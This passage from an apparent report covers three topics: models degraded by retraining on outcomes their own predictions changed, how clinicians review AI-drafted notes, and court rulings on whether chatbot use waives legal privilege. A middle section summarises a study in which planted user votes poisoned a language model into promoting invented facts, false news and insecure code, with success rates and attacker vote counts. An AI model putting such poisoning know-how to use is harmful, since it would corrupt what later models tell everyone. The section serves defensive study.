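That is a surprisingly large drop for so few changed outcomes. Averaged over all retraining rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of the outcomes changed, and to 0.41 when 50% did, so ten times as many changes caused less than twice the drop. Part of the drop at 5% may have occurred because the simulation also turned 1% of the model's correct all-clears into bad outcomes, to represent neglected patients. Performance also fluctuated a lot between rounds.

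Acting on one model's predictions can degrade the training data for a later model. In another scenario, the hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When acting on the first model's predictions prevented 18 of those deaths, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When it prevented 185, specificity fell to 0.54.

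The final version of the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, and the later model in the kidney scenario lost 8% to 15%. In a third scenario, running two models at once reduced the effective accuracy of each by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction could make the other out of date.

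*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory behind such results. Once doctors act on a risk score, the score becomes one of the causes of the outcome it predicts, and an update that ignores this gets the risks wrong. Scotland's health service has had to deal with this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of its risk score for emergency hospital admissions. General practitioners could already see the third version and might have intervened because of it.

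Hospitals can still benefit from retraining. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model retrained every six months averaged 85.9% accuracy over six years, compared with 83.0% for one that was never retrained. That study examined how well retraining copes with changes in patients and practice over time, whereas the harm in the other simulations came from the model's influence on its own labels.

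### How far the results apply to language models

The mechanism should also apply to drafted notes and contracts, but the percentages should not. A false prediction of death can change what happens to the patient, and nobody can then observe what would have happened without it. A false sentence in a note at first changes only the record, so a developer who has a recording of the visit can still check the note against it, although this takes time and means keeping more confidential data.

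Language models also learn from many sources besides signed drafts. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did more damage than rare ones when developers discarded the older data, but not when they kept it. A provider that fine-tunes only on the latest month of accepted drafts would therefore face the greater risk.

The size of language models is a concern. In the 2022 study, when false alarms started at 20% of survivors, the largest of five models deteriorated much faster than the simplest because it could fit the false labels more closely. Standard techniques that discourage overfitting substantially reduced the damage. All five models were tiny compared with a chatbot, so the result suggests only that larger models may deteriorate faster, not by how much.

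I.M. Matters reports that an editorial published with the 2023 study compared its results to the collapse of language models trained repeatedly on their own output. The comparison is loose, because a doctor has at least had the chance to review a signed note. How contaminated the labels are depends mainly on how much the doctor noticed.

### How often doctors correct AI drafts

Studies of AI-drafted notes usually measure how much physicians edit, which is easier to count than the errors they catch. In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI tool in July and August 2024. Among the 960 notes with detailed editing data, the median share of words changed was 9.0%, and 14.9% of the notes were left untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. A provider that treats every signature as equal approval therefore gives the same weight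 to a physician who rewrites most of the draft as to one who changes about 2% of it.

About 5% of the notes the Davis physicians assessed contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes. The physicians were volunteers who assessed draft notes from their own visits, and newer tools may make fewer mistakes.

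*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covered 248 notes. When reviewing a draft, doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. These word counts don't show whether the drafts contained few false statements or the doctors overlooked some.

Notes produced by speech recognition give a more direct measure. The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. That is well above the 50% needed in the lease example. But speech recognition often produces visibly garbled words, which are easier to catch than a fluent invented sentence in an AI draft. Omissions are also hard to spot, according to the review, because the doctor has to notice something that isn't there. They were the most common error at Davis, affecting 18% of the assessed notes.

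Doctors' edits can also correct a model's confidence. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that, in the passages doctors replaced, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A developer who trains only on drafts that doctors accepted unchanged, rather than on the final notes, would lose those corrections and might end up with a model that sounds too certain.

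Doctors often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians in a Dutch hospital started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of its text. Clinicians therefore kept more than a tenth of the draft for only about a quarter of all the messages. Accepted drafts are a selected sample, probably with too many easy questions, so a model trained on them learns little about answering hard ones.

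### When experts are better raters than the public

A provider might reply that it should trust the approval of professional users, because a cardiologist can see that a dose is wrong when a patient could not. The evidence on edits partly supports this. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed 200 visits and found that doctors most often changed clinical facts. The frequency of edits was 40.0% for orders, such as lab tests, and 7.2% for language style. Edits to clinical facts contain information that a member of the public could not have supplied.

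Experts are most reliable when they have a reason to check an answer and can do so quickly, for example by running code or looking up a cited case. When checking is difficult, their feedback reflects how convincing the answer looked rather than the result of a test. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that showing the system's reasons does not consistently help and sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more.

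An AI suggestion can also anchor an expert by pulling their judgement towards it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct when the suggestion was wrong |
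|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. If a developer used their ratings as labels, most labels for those mammograms would be wrong, and many would presumably repeat the system's mistake. The experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary practice, because the researchers built up the radiologists' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong.

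Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. For one of the two groups, researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group that received sound advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, with a gap of 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis.

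Asking experts to rate AI answers may work better than relying on what they sign. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to give biased AI answers neutral or negative ratings, yet their diagnoses after seeing those answers often stayed the same or got worse. Developers could therefore use ratings to spot biased answers even when those answers had influenced the doctor. The study's estimates are very imprecise.

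Time pressure makes careful review less likely. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing notes, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Expertise also helps less when errors are discovered late. A doctor may sign a note with a plausible diagnosis and learn eight months later that it was wrong. If the AI provider retrains its model every month, it could train eight versions on the note before then. The corrected diagnosis will usually appear in a new note, while the old note stays in the training data, still marked as approved by the doctor. A lawyer may never find out that a clause was defective, because most contracts do not end in a dispute.

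Asking the doctor again is not a reliable check either, because, as Adam and colleagues point out, clinicians who have seen a prediction may be biased by it. They suggest recording a clinician's opinion before and immediately after the prediction for a random sample of patients, and leaving unreliable predictions out of the next update. A law firm could do the same by having a lawyer note the legal deadline in a few leases before opening the draft. The firm would then know how many errors its lawyers make with and without the model.

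### Votes cast to change the model

Other misleading votes are deliberate. A drug company might want a chatbot to recommend its product, or a law firm that represents landlords might want it to say that a disputed clause is enforceable. Someone who plants votes tries to change what a later model tells everyone, including people who never saw the original conversation.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could change a model by planting votes. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the replies, but could not write the replies or access the training system. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback and trained a model with 7 billion weights directly on the combined data, without a separate reward model. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

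| What the votes promoted | Type of test | Planted answers before training | Planted answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Choice of two answers | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts |
| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 34% | 80.7% |
| Code with a security flaw | Choice of two answers | Not stated | 53% |
| Code with a security flaw | Writing code freely | Not stated | 60% |

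The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so routine capability tests would not have revealed the attack.

The results were much weaker when the model answered questions about the animal or the news in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them planted, it reverted to its earlier answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The flawed code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and the training only had to make it do so more often. By the same reasoning, planted votes might more easily shift a model towards one of two existing readings of a statute than make it present an invented court case as real.

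The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the invented animal with a method that learns from pairs of answers. They describe the effects as comparable, but the reported figures were 11% when the model chose between two answers and 5% when it answered freely, which looks much weaker than the original 51% to 65%.

### How many votes an attacker would need

In the financial news experiment, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not on their share of the data. The effect became statistically significant at 100 planted examples. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects, so it does little to offset planted votes that all push the model in the same direction. They cite 2025 research by Souly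 and colleagues, which found that other kinds of data poisoning also depended on the absolute number of malicious examples.

This should worry specialists more than most users. Thousands of people might vote on an answer about a common drug, and some would contradict a false claim, but very few would vote on an answer about a rare disease or an obscure tax rule. The experiments did not test the natural defence, which would be honest votes on the same question.

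An attacker needs an account whose feedback the provider uses for training, which normally means a consumer account. The model must also produce the planted statement at least some of the time, since the attacker can only vote on what it writes. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to produce the planted statement in 43% of attempts, but they did not train it on the votes, so their result does not show that the whole attack would work on a commercial model.

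Limiting the votes counted from each account would force an attacker to use more accounts. If 100 planted votes were enough and the provider counted at most five votes per account on any subject, the attacker would need 20 accounts. If the provider also selected one vote in 100 at random for training, the attacker would need about 10,000 votes from 2,000 accounts. Random selection helps only if the number of planted votes left is small, whatever their share of the data, so a provider that collects more data can lose the benefit.

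Filters could flag many similar prompts, a burst of votes on one claim, or approval of statements that contradict reliable sources. They would probably catch a clumsy attack, but a filter that removes unusual claims could also remove a specialist's correct objection to a common mistake. The study did not test filters or account limits, and it could not evaluate any safeguards that commercial systems already have.

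*LLM Hypnosis* demonstrates the attack on simulated logs and does not document a real attack on a public chatbot. A real one could be hard to recognise. If 100 lawyers who represent landlords each approve an answer that favours landlords, some may be trying to influence the next model and others may just agree with the answer. Their votes would look the same in the provider's logs, and a limit of five votes per account would not exclude any of them.

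## Whether using an AI tool waives legal privilege

A client can lose legal protection for the settlement memo even if no provider trains a model on it. The opponent in the contract dispute could seek the $4.2 million figure by asking a court to make the client, the lawyer or the provider hand over the conversation. The court would then have to decide whether the law protects it. American judges began to rule on this question in February 2026, and their first decisions seemed to contradict each other.

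### What each protection covers and how it is lost

Attorney-client privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, they intend it to be confidential and keep it so, and its purpose is to obtain or give legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) took this three-part test from earlier case law. Courts apply it narrowly because every privilege keeps relevant evidence out of a case. The privilege covers only the communication, not the facts in it. For example, an opponent cannot demand the client's email to the lawyer about a late delivery but can ask the client under oath when the goods arrived.

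Work-product protection has different requirements. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial, even if nobody sent them to a lawyer. But an opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and theories much more strongly.

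Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, explains that the two protections are also lost in different ways. Voluntary disclosure to almost any outsider waives attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection is lost only if the holder discloses the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. If the lawyer showed the settlement memo to the client's banker, the client might lose the privilege but keep the work-product protection, because the banker is not the opponent.

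### Four outcomes that people run together

Lawyers often say that a user has "waived privilege" by typing into a chatbot when they mean one of several things.

| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege never arose | An element was missing from the start | A client who has not yet hired a lawyer asks a chatbot whether to settle |
| Waiver | The holder gave a privileged communication to an outsider | The client pastes the lawyer's advice into a chatbot |
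| Breach of confidence | A professional disclosed something they had a duty to keep secret | The lawyer pastes in the memo without the client's consent |
| Court-ordered production | A court made somebody hand over stored conversations | A provider has to give its logs to the other side in a lawsuit |

If privilege never arose, the opponent may get the AI conversation, but the client's separate emails with the lawyer remain protected. If privilege was waived, the opponent can also argue that the original advice has lost its protection. A breach of confidence exposes the lawyer to discipline whether or not a court sees the text. Only the holder can waive privilege, so a provider that obeys a court order does not waive its users' privilege, but a user who never hears of the order cannot object to it.

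### The argument from the provider's terms

The argument that training defeats privilege relies on the provider's terms, which allow it to train on conversations and disclose them to others. A user who has accepted those terms cannot reasonably expect confidentiality, which privilege requires. On this argument, the conversation is not privileged, and any privileged text in it has lost its protection.

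The weakest step in the argument is inferring, from what the terms allow, how much confidentiality a user can expect. Lawyers entrust confidential text to email and storage companies whose staff could read it, and courts do not usually treat this as publication. The conclusion also covers only attorney-client privilege. A document can be work product without being confidential in the same sense, so a user might lose the privilege claim and still keep the opponent from reading the chat.

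Whether a provider trains on a conversation may matter less to privilege than it seems to. A user who opts out of training has still agreed that the provider may store the conversation and, in some circumstances, disclose it. If that agreement is enough to destroy confidentiality, opting out does not preserve privilege. Otherwise, anyone who argues that training waives privilege has to explain why adding the text to a training set destroys confidentiality when no person outside the provider has seen it.

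### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that prosecutors were targeting him, he used Claude to prepare reports on the arguments he might make in his defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he typed in some things they had told him and later shared the results with them. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled from the bench on 10 February 2026 that prosecutors could read the documents, and published his reasons a week later.

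Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two, and perhaps all three, elements of privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff considered enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties.

Rakoff considered the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. The defence said that Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But his lawyers had not told him to use it, so Rakoff considered whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice.

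The fact that Claude is not a lawyer may not settle whether privilege applies. A client who writes notes on paper, meaning to show them to a lawyer, may be able to claim privilege for them even though no lawyer was present. Rakoff accepted that such notes are different, because Heppner had first shared their equivalent "with a third-party, Claude". The outcome therefore depends on whether a chatbot is more like a person to whom Heppner disclosed his thoughts or the paper he wrote them on.

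Commentators disagree on this point. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, criticised the ruling in "The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor". The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against their criticism. Rakoff anticipated the criticism and replied that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". That is a good answer to anyone who wants a new privilege for conversations with AI, but a weaker one to Heppner, who did have a relationship with human lawyers and said he was preparing to talk to them.

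Some of what Heppner typed into Claude was information from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. This is the opinion's only finding of waiver. It is a few lines long and responds to a point the defence made in passing, but it is the part of the opinion that should worry lawyers most, because much of what they would paste into a chatbot is already privileged.

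The opinion leaves open whether privilege could have applied if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. In that case, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent. He was referring to a line of cases that began with *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs.

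Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, for reasons unrelated to training or disclosure. Heppner had prepared them on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect the defence strategy when he wrote them. Rakoff therefore found no work-product protection that Heppner could have waived. Some summaries of the case get this wrong, including one by the law firm Foley & Lardner, which says that *Heppner* treats sharing text with an AI tool as a waiver of that protection.

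According to the US Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025), a jury convicted Heppner of fraud on 7 May 2026, and the court later moved sentencing to 21 October. An appeal could put the privilege question before the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in New York.

### What Anthropic was doing with conversations at the time

The opinion relies on the 19 February 2025 version of Anthropic's privacy policy, but quotes only the word "train" from what the policy says about training, which makes training sound routine. The opinion does not mention that, before its August 2025 update, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. Heppner's reports would have stayed out of the training data unless he had agreed to training, rated an answer or triggered a safety flag.

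Rakoff writes only that Heppner used Claude in 2025, after the subpoena and before his arrest in early November. Some of the exchanges may have come after the August update, when training depended on a different choice. To tell whether the exchanges could be used for training, one would need the date of each one and Heppner's account settings, and Rakoff discusses neither.

The correction probably would not have changed the result. Rakoff also relied on a term that let Anthropic disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena. That term is a better reason than training to doubt that the exchanges were confidential, because Anthropic could lawfully have given the text to somebody who would read it. *Heppner* is weak authority for the claim that training defeats privilege, because training was one of several permissions in the policy, the policy supported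 one of three grounds, and Rakoff thought another ground sufficient by itself.

### Four rulings that protected AI conversations

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, rejected Gilbarco's demand for all documents and information about Sohyon Warner's use of AI tools in her employment lawsuit against the company. Warner had no lawyer by then. Patti held that the material was work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if people administer them.

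The ruling is narrower than its best-known sentence suggests. Patti denied Gilbarco's motion mainly because it was filed 18 days after the discovery deadline, then explained that work-product protection would have defeated it anyway. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege.

The remark about administrators is also too brief about a real issue, because OpenAI has contractors who read users' conversations. This barely weakens the conclusion about work product, since a contractor who evaluates models is not Warner's opponent. It would matter more in a dispute about privilege, where disclosure to any outsider can be enough to waive it.

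In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave the fullest defence of this position in *Morgan v. V2X*, the discrimination case in which it also restricted the use of AI on the other side's confidential documents. It pointed out that Rule 26(b)(3) protects what a party prepares, whether or not a lawyer is involved. Some courts had protected only lawyers' work until the drafters amended the rule in 1970. A litigant without a lawyer has to be both party and advocate, and the court saw no reason to give them less protection than a law firm.

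The court then addressed the argument based on the terms. It accepted that the popular chatbots collect users' data for training, but held that this does not automatically waive protection, because an adversary was "highly unlikely" to obtain the text unless some legal process compelled its disclosure. If the mere possibility of a court order were enough to waive work-product protection, no document in a lawyer's files would be protected. That is a response to the possible objection that the court's reasoning is circular because the parties were arguing about exactly such a process.

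The first state-court rulings came in June, one day apart. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately read the ChatGPT conversations that Tate Group had withheld. He found that most were work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection. According to Foley & Lardner, he also ordered Tate Group to produce certain pages that did not qualify and to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT.

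In a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the conversations that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to prepare court papers, and for every prompt that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. New York protects only material that a party prepared solely for litigation, and Fischer did not examine whether each conversation met that standard. A prompt mentioning one of the plaintiffs might have been about ordinary business. The Texas method of reading the conversations first takes more of a judge's time but separates litigation material from ordinary business.

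These rulings have limited weight as precedent, and none comes from an appeals court. Reyes (2026), in *Work Product Is Not for Sale*, notes that the Texas ruling is a short entry in the court's minutes and is not final. Twigger, host of a podcast on electronic discovery, describes a May 2026 order in the Connecticut case *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* that likewise exists only as text on the docket. New York's formal rule on AI in court, in force since 1 June, concerns fabricated citations and leaves privilege to judges.

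### How much the courts really disagree

| Ruling | Who used the AI tool | How the other side tried to get the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Search of his home | Neither privileged nor work product |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Request to the plaintiff | Work product |
| *Morgan* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Request for the tool's name | Work product available, but not for the name |
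| *Tate* | A company with lawyers | Request to the company | Mostly work product |
| *Assini* | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI | Protected as litigation preparation |

These cases do not conflict on attorney-client privilege, because only the *Heppner* court decided that question. In the other four, the courts protected the conversations as work product or its New York equivalent, so those cases are not authority for the claim that a chatbot conversation remains privileged.

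Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, attribute the difference between the work-product rulings mostly to the facts. They call *Heppner* an outlier and write that all four civil rulings distinguished it because Heppner had lawyers but acted apart from them. This oversimplifies the rulings. Patti's order does not mention *Heppner*, whose written opinion came out a week later. Tate Group also had lawyers, but the court still protected its conversations.

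The wording of the rules explains more of the difference between the two cases. The Texas Lawbook compares them and finds that the users did much the same thing but the courts read their work-product rules differently. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party", much as Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) does, so a client's own notes can qualify. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case, where that rule does not apply, and relied on decisions that describe the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking.

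Even so, some disagreement remains. To reach his conclusion, Rakoff had to reject *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier New York civil ruling that protected documents a plaintiff had prepared for litigation without a lawyer's direction. He did not limit his disagreement with its reasoning to criminal cases, and the text of the civil rule makes his position hard to defend in civil cases.

The way the government got the documents also hurt Heppner. A federal criminal rule lets defendants withhold from pretrial discovery reports they made while defending the case. Heppner invoked the rule, but Rakoff held that it did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant. A defendant facing an ordinary discovery request for the same reports would have had a much better argument.

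### Whether a chatbot is like email

The best argument against automatic waiver is that modern lawyers could hardly work under it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up all rights to confidentiality because Google stores their messages. It cited *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in email stored by their provider. The Colorado court acknowledged that *Warshak* was about government searches, which come under different law, and took from it only the principle that sending text through another company's system does not forfeit all privacy.

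Reyes makes the same point with the example of a taqueria owner whose employee slips on a wet floor. The owner asks ChatGPT to help summarise what happened, saves the summary in Google Docs and prints it for a lawyer. Nobody would say that storing the summary on Google's servers waived its protection. If sending the text to OpenAI's servers does, large companies with negotiated contracts will keep work-product protection while people who rely on cheap consumer accounts lose it.

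Rakoff replied to the comparison that word processing in the cloud does not make a document privileged either. This is true but does not address the argument, which is that using software should not remove a protection the document would otherwise have. A more serious difference is that a consumer chatbot's provider may reserve the right to train on the text and have people read it, terms a law firm would not accept from its email provider. The comparison is therefore convincing for a business account that forbids both, but weaker for a personal account on default settings.

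The Colorado court went further and suggested that the case for privacy is stronger for chatbots than for email, because chatbots invite candour and simulate empathy. That explains why people expect privacy, but whether the expectation is reasonable depends on what the provider may do with the text.

### The British remark about the "public domain"

The strictest statement comes from a British immigration tribunal in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Lindsley, Keith and Blundell, 2026), usually called *Munir*. The tribunal was dealing with lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, mentioned at the hearing that he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploaded government decision letters for it to summarise. The tribunal observed that putting such documents into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on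 the internet in the public domain", breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It added that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot do not carry these risks.

This describes the technology incorrectly. ChatGPT is not open source software, which anyone may inspect and modify. The Law Society Gazette suggests reading the phrase as "public or consumer AI tools". Text typed into ChatGPT goes into the provider's logs, which the public cannot search, and does not appear on the internet. Even if the provider trains on that text, a later model is unlikely to reveal a memo that appears in a single conversation.

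A product's brand name is a poor guide to confidentiality, even for Copilot, which the tribunal favoured. Microsoft trained on consumer Copilot conversations by default in 2025, so a solicitor using Copilot at home might have been no better off than one using ChatGPT.

In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Fields argues that the passage carries little legal weight. The case was mainly about supervision, nobody argued the point about confidentiality, and the tribunal heard no evidence on how the tools work. The passage has still been influential, and both the barristers' regulator and the Law Society cite its warning in their guidance.

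Fields thinks the tribunal's distinction is roughly right, but for the wrong reason. Copilot also processes documents on computers outside the firm's control. A business user is protected by contract terms that bar the provider from retaining the text, training on it or letting people read it. On this view, *Munir* and *Heppner* are consistent, because in both the user loses confidentiality by consenting to let an outsider see or reuse the material. Fields's practical test is whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data.

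That test is easy to apply and probably stricter than the law requires. A provider whose staff may open a conversation to investigate abuse would fail it, although the company that stores a firm's files may have a similar right. Fields also discusses research that reconstructs text from embeddings, the lists of numbers into which software converts a document. This research is mostly irrelevant to privilege, since nobody needs to reconstruct the text if the provider's logs hold the original.

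### Through the model or through the logs

The other side did not try to extract the text from a trained model in any of the American cases. The FBI took Heppner's text from his home, Gilbarco and Legacy asked their opponents for it, and the plaintiffs in *Assini* asked OpenAI. These routes provide the exact words, with dates, in a form that a court will accept, while a model would offer at best an unconfirmed figure.

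The difference matters because the test for waiving work-product protection is whether the disclosure made an adversary substantially more likely to get the material. If a later model gave the $4.2 million figure in one answer per million, an opponent who asked 1,000 times would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. On present evidence, training adds very little to that risk. Storage adds more because it creates a copy that a court can order someone to produce.

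The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how large such an order can be. News organisations and authors wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users. On 5 January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld two orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs, including prompts and answers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The judge rejected OpenAI's objections, finding that the magistrate judge who issued the orders had not ignored users' privacy or less burdensome options, according to Mealey's' *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal, Schliep (2026) reports in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*.

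These orders pose little danger to any one lawyer. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so a random sample of 20 million would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance, or less, of including a given conversation. The recipients are suing OpenAI and have no interest in the client's contract dispute. But de-identification may leave the client's name and the settlement figure in a pasted memo, and the lawyer would probably never learn that the memo was in the sample.

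Six weeks after the January ruling in the copyright case, Rakoff quoted it to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a chatbot and that its provider retains. But the court in that case was weighing the privacy of a de-identified sample against the plaintiffs' need for evidence. Its ruling does not settle whether one identified person's notes for a lawyer are confidential.

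### The settlement memo, typed by three people

Suppose the contract dispute is in an American federal court and somebody enters the $4.2 million ceiling into a personal chatbot account. Whether this waives privilege depends heavily on who typed it and why.

| Who typed it | Attorney-client privilege under *Heppner* | Work product under *Heppner* | Work product under *Morgan* and *Tate* |
|---|---|---|---|
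| The lawyer | At risk of waiver | Protected | Protected |
| The client alone | None for the chat; waived for any advice pasted in | None for the client's own notes | Protected if prepared for the lawsuit |
| The client on the lawyer's instruction | Arguable | Protected | Protected |

The memo is privileged when the lawyer pastes it in, because it records what the client said in confidence. Under the reasoning in Rakoff's footnote, pasting it in would waive that privilege. The client could answer that the privilege belongs to the client, who never agreed to waive it, and that the lawyer was using a tool, not confiding in anyone. None of the five American rulings concerns a lawyer's own use, so either side could win.

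The opponent probably still could not obtain the memo. A lawyer wrote it for a lawsuit, which makes it work product even by Rakoff's demanding standard, and the chatbot's provider is not the adversary. But the lawyer may have breached the duty of confidentiality by pasting it into the chatbot without the client's informed consent, which the American Bar Association requires for tools that learn from what users enter. A disciplinary board could therefore punish the lawyer even if a court keeps the figure from the opponent.

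A client who acts alone is in the weakest position. If the client types "I'd pay up to $4.2 million, is my case strong?" before speaking to a lawyer, the chat is not privileged under *Heppner*, and forwarding the answer to the lawyer later does not make it privileged. Whether the chat is work product would depend on the court. Under the text of the federal civil rule, it should qualify if the client expected litigation and was preparing for it, but it would not if the client was only wondering whether to renew the contract.

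If the same client pastes in the lawyer's memo, the footnote applies directly, and the opponent can argue that the client has waived privilege in the advice itself. Work-product protection would still cover the memo, but not an older email in which the lawyer advised on the contract before any dispute was anticipated. A waiver of privilege would leave that email unprotected.

The lawyer's instruction brings the chat within Rakoff's definition of work product, as something prepared at a lawyer's behest. It also supports the claim that the chatbot acted as the lawyer's agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*. But the instruction does not make the chat confidential. An accountant who works for a lawyer is expected to keep the client's secrets, whereas the terms of a personal account may let the provider train on them, show them to reviewers or disclose them in a dispute. A lawyer who wants to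 rely on these arguments would do better to give the instruction in writing before the client starts typing, and to have the client use an account whose contract prohibits all three.

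## Which safeguards remove the risks and which only reduce them

A developer can protect confidential text before collecting it, while preparing the data, during training or after the model is finished. Protection before collection is the most complete, because a model cannot memorise a memo it was never trained on. Most of the later safeguards only make a leak less likely.

### Contracts that forbid training or storage

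If a provider keeps its promise not to train on a lawyer's conversation, its models cannot memorise a memo from it. The lawyer pays only for a suitable account, but cannot check that the provider keeps its promise. The provider's logs still contain the memo, so a wrong setting or a mislabelled dataset could lead to its use in training, and a court could order the provider to produce it.

Zero data retention also deals with the logs. The provider does not store the text after processing it, so nobody can later train on the memo, or steal or subpoena it from the provider. The exceptions vary by provider and service, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). For example, a provider may keep text that its safety systems flag or that the law requires it to preserve. Features such as saved files and chat history need storage,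 so the lawyer has to ask whether the arrangement covers the feature that will receive the memo. If the lawyer uses another company's product built on the provider's model, that company may keep its own logs.

### When nobody kept a record

A less obvious drawback of zero data retention is that the customer may be unable to show what its AI did. On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. In the memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI system did.

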